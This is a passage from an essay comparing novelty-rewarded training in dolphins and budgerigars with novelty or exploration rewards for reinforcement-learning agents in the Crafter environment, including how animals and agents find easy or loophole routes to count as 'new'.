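Each dolphin could perform far more behaviours than it used in an average trial, so most runs probably didn't end because the dolphin ran out of ideas. Kuczaj and Eskelinen describe the task as a test of memory more than of creativity, and suggest that the dolphins differed in how well they remembered what they had just done. Crafter agents face the same problem when the screen doesn't show which rewards they have already collected.

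The dolphins also found easy ways to be different. One was to add something to a previous behaviour. A dolphin might make a sound, then make a sound while swimming in a circle, then do both while spitting water. Alfonz built on his previous behaviour in this way 24% of the time and Leo 17%. Each step counted as new, much as every colour of carpet would on a list that is too detailed.

Lawrence and colleagues found that the dolphins favoured behaviours that took little effort. Alfonz and Kimbit never used a high-energy behaviour, such as a jump, and all three dolphins most often chose behaviours that had earned them the most fish during these trials. The only entirely new behaviours were some sounds that Alfonz and Leo made. Lawrence and colleagues contrast this with the 1969 results and conclude that it is hard to get new behaviour on request. But their rule didn't require new behaviour,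 since the dolphins could use the same familiar behaviours in every trial. In the 1969 study, Malia and Hou were not supposed to earn fish for anything that had worked in an earlier session.

New behaviour can still appear under the easier rule, which requires only something different. *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss, 2019) reports new behaviour from two dolphins trained under this rule at an aquarium in Baltimore. Kuczaj and Eskelinen also recorded behaviours that trainers had never rewarded before, and Leo produced the most.

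Pryor and Chase describe a lag rule under which budgerigars earned food for a call that differed enough from up to three previous calls. Most birds changed or recombined calls they already knew, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall of its box. Pryor and Chase regard the pecking as evidence of true novelty, though it was also a loophole if the aim was a wider range of calls.

### From animals to artificial agents

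These experiments strengthen the case that rewarding only what is new increases variety, because two of them changed the rule while keeping the kind of reward the same. They give less support to the idea that the rule leads to difficult skills, because none of the tasks had a long chain of prerequisites like the one leading to a diamond. A dolphin can roll over or flick its tail at any moment, and a pigeon can peck either key.

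The largest difference is that an animal can stop taking part. Pryor and Chase warn that an animal may give up entirely if rewards stop for too long, and they recommend rewarding many kinds of behaviour at a high rate. Hou was given unearned fish for the same reason. Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, they suggest that the task was rewarding in itself, since the 12 dolphins they tested in Honduras kept trying after mistakes. But the dolphins were still earning rewards for correct responses, which is reason enough to continue. The dolphins with less experience produced fewer innovative behaviours, but they were also the youngest, so age may explain some of the difference.

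A neural network needs no encouragement to continue, because the training program keeps running and updating it whether or not it earns any reward. Unearned rewards would not help, because the value network would learn to predict them and they would cancel out of the advantage. The closest an agent comes to leaving is ending the episode early, as Naderi and colleagues' agent did by walking into lava.

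Withholding rewards also has a weaker effect on a network than on an animal. When a familiar action stops earning rewards, the policy shifts towards other actions only until the value network predicts no reward. The agent can then keep repeating a useless action, much as Hou kept circling. Hou's trainers could intervene with a fish or shape a new movement, but the designer of an automated training run has to plan such help in advance, for example by adding an entropy bonus or rewards for easier steps.
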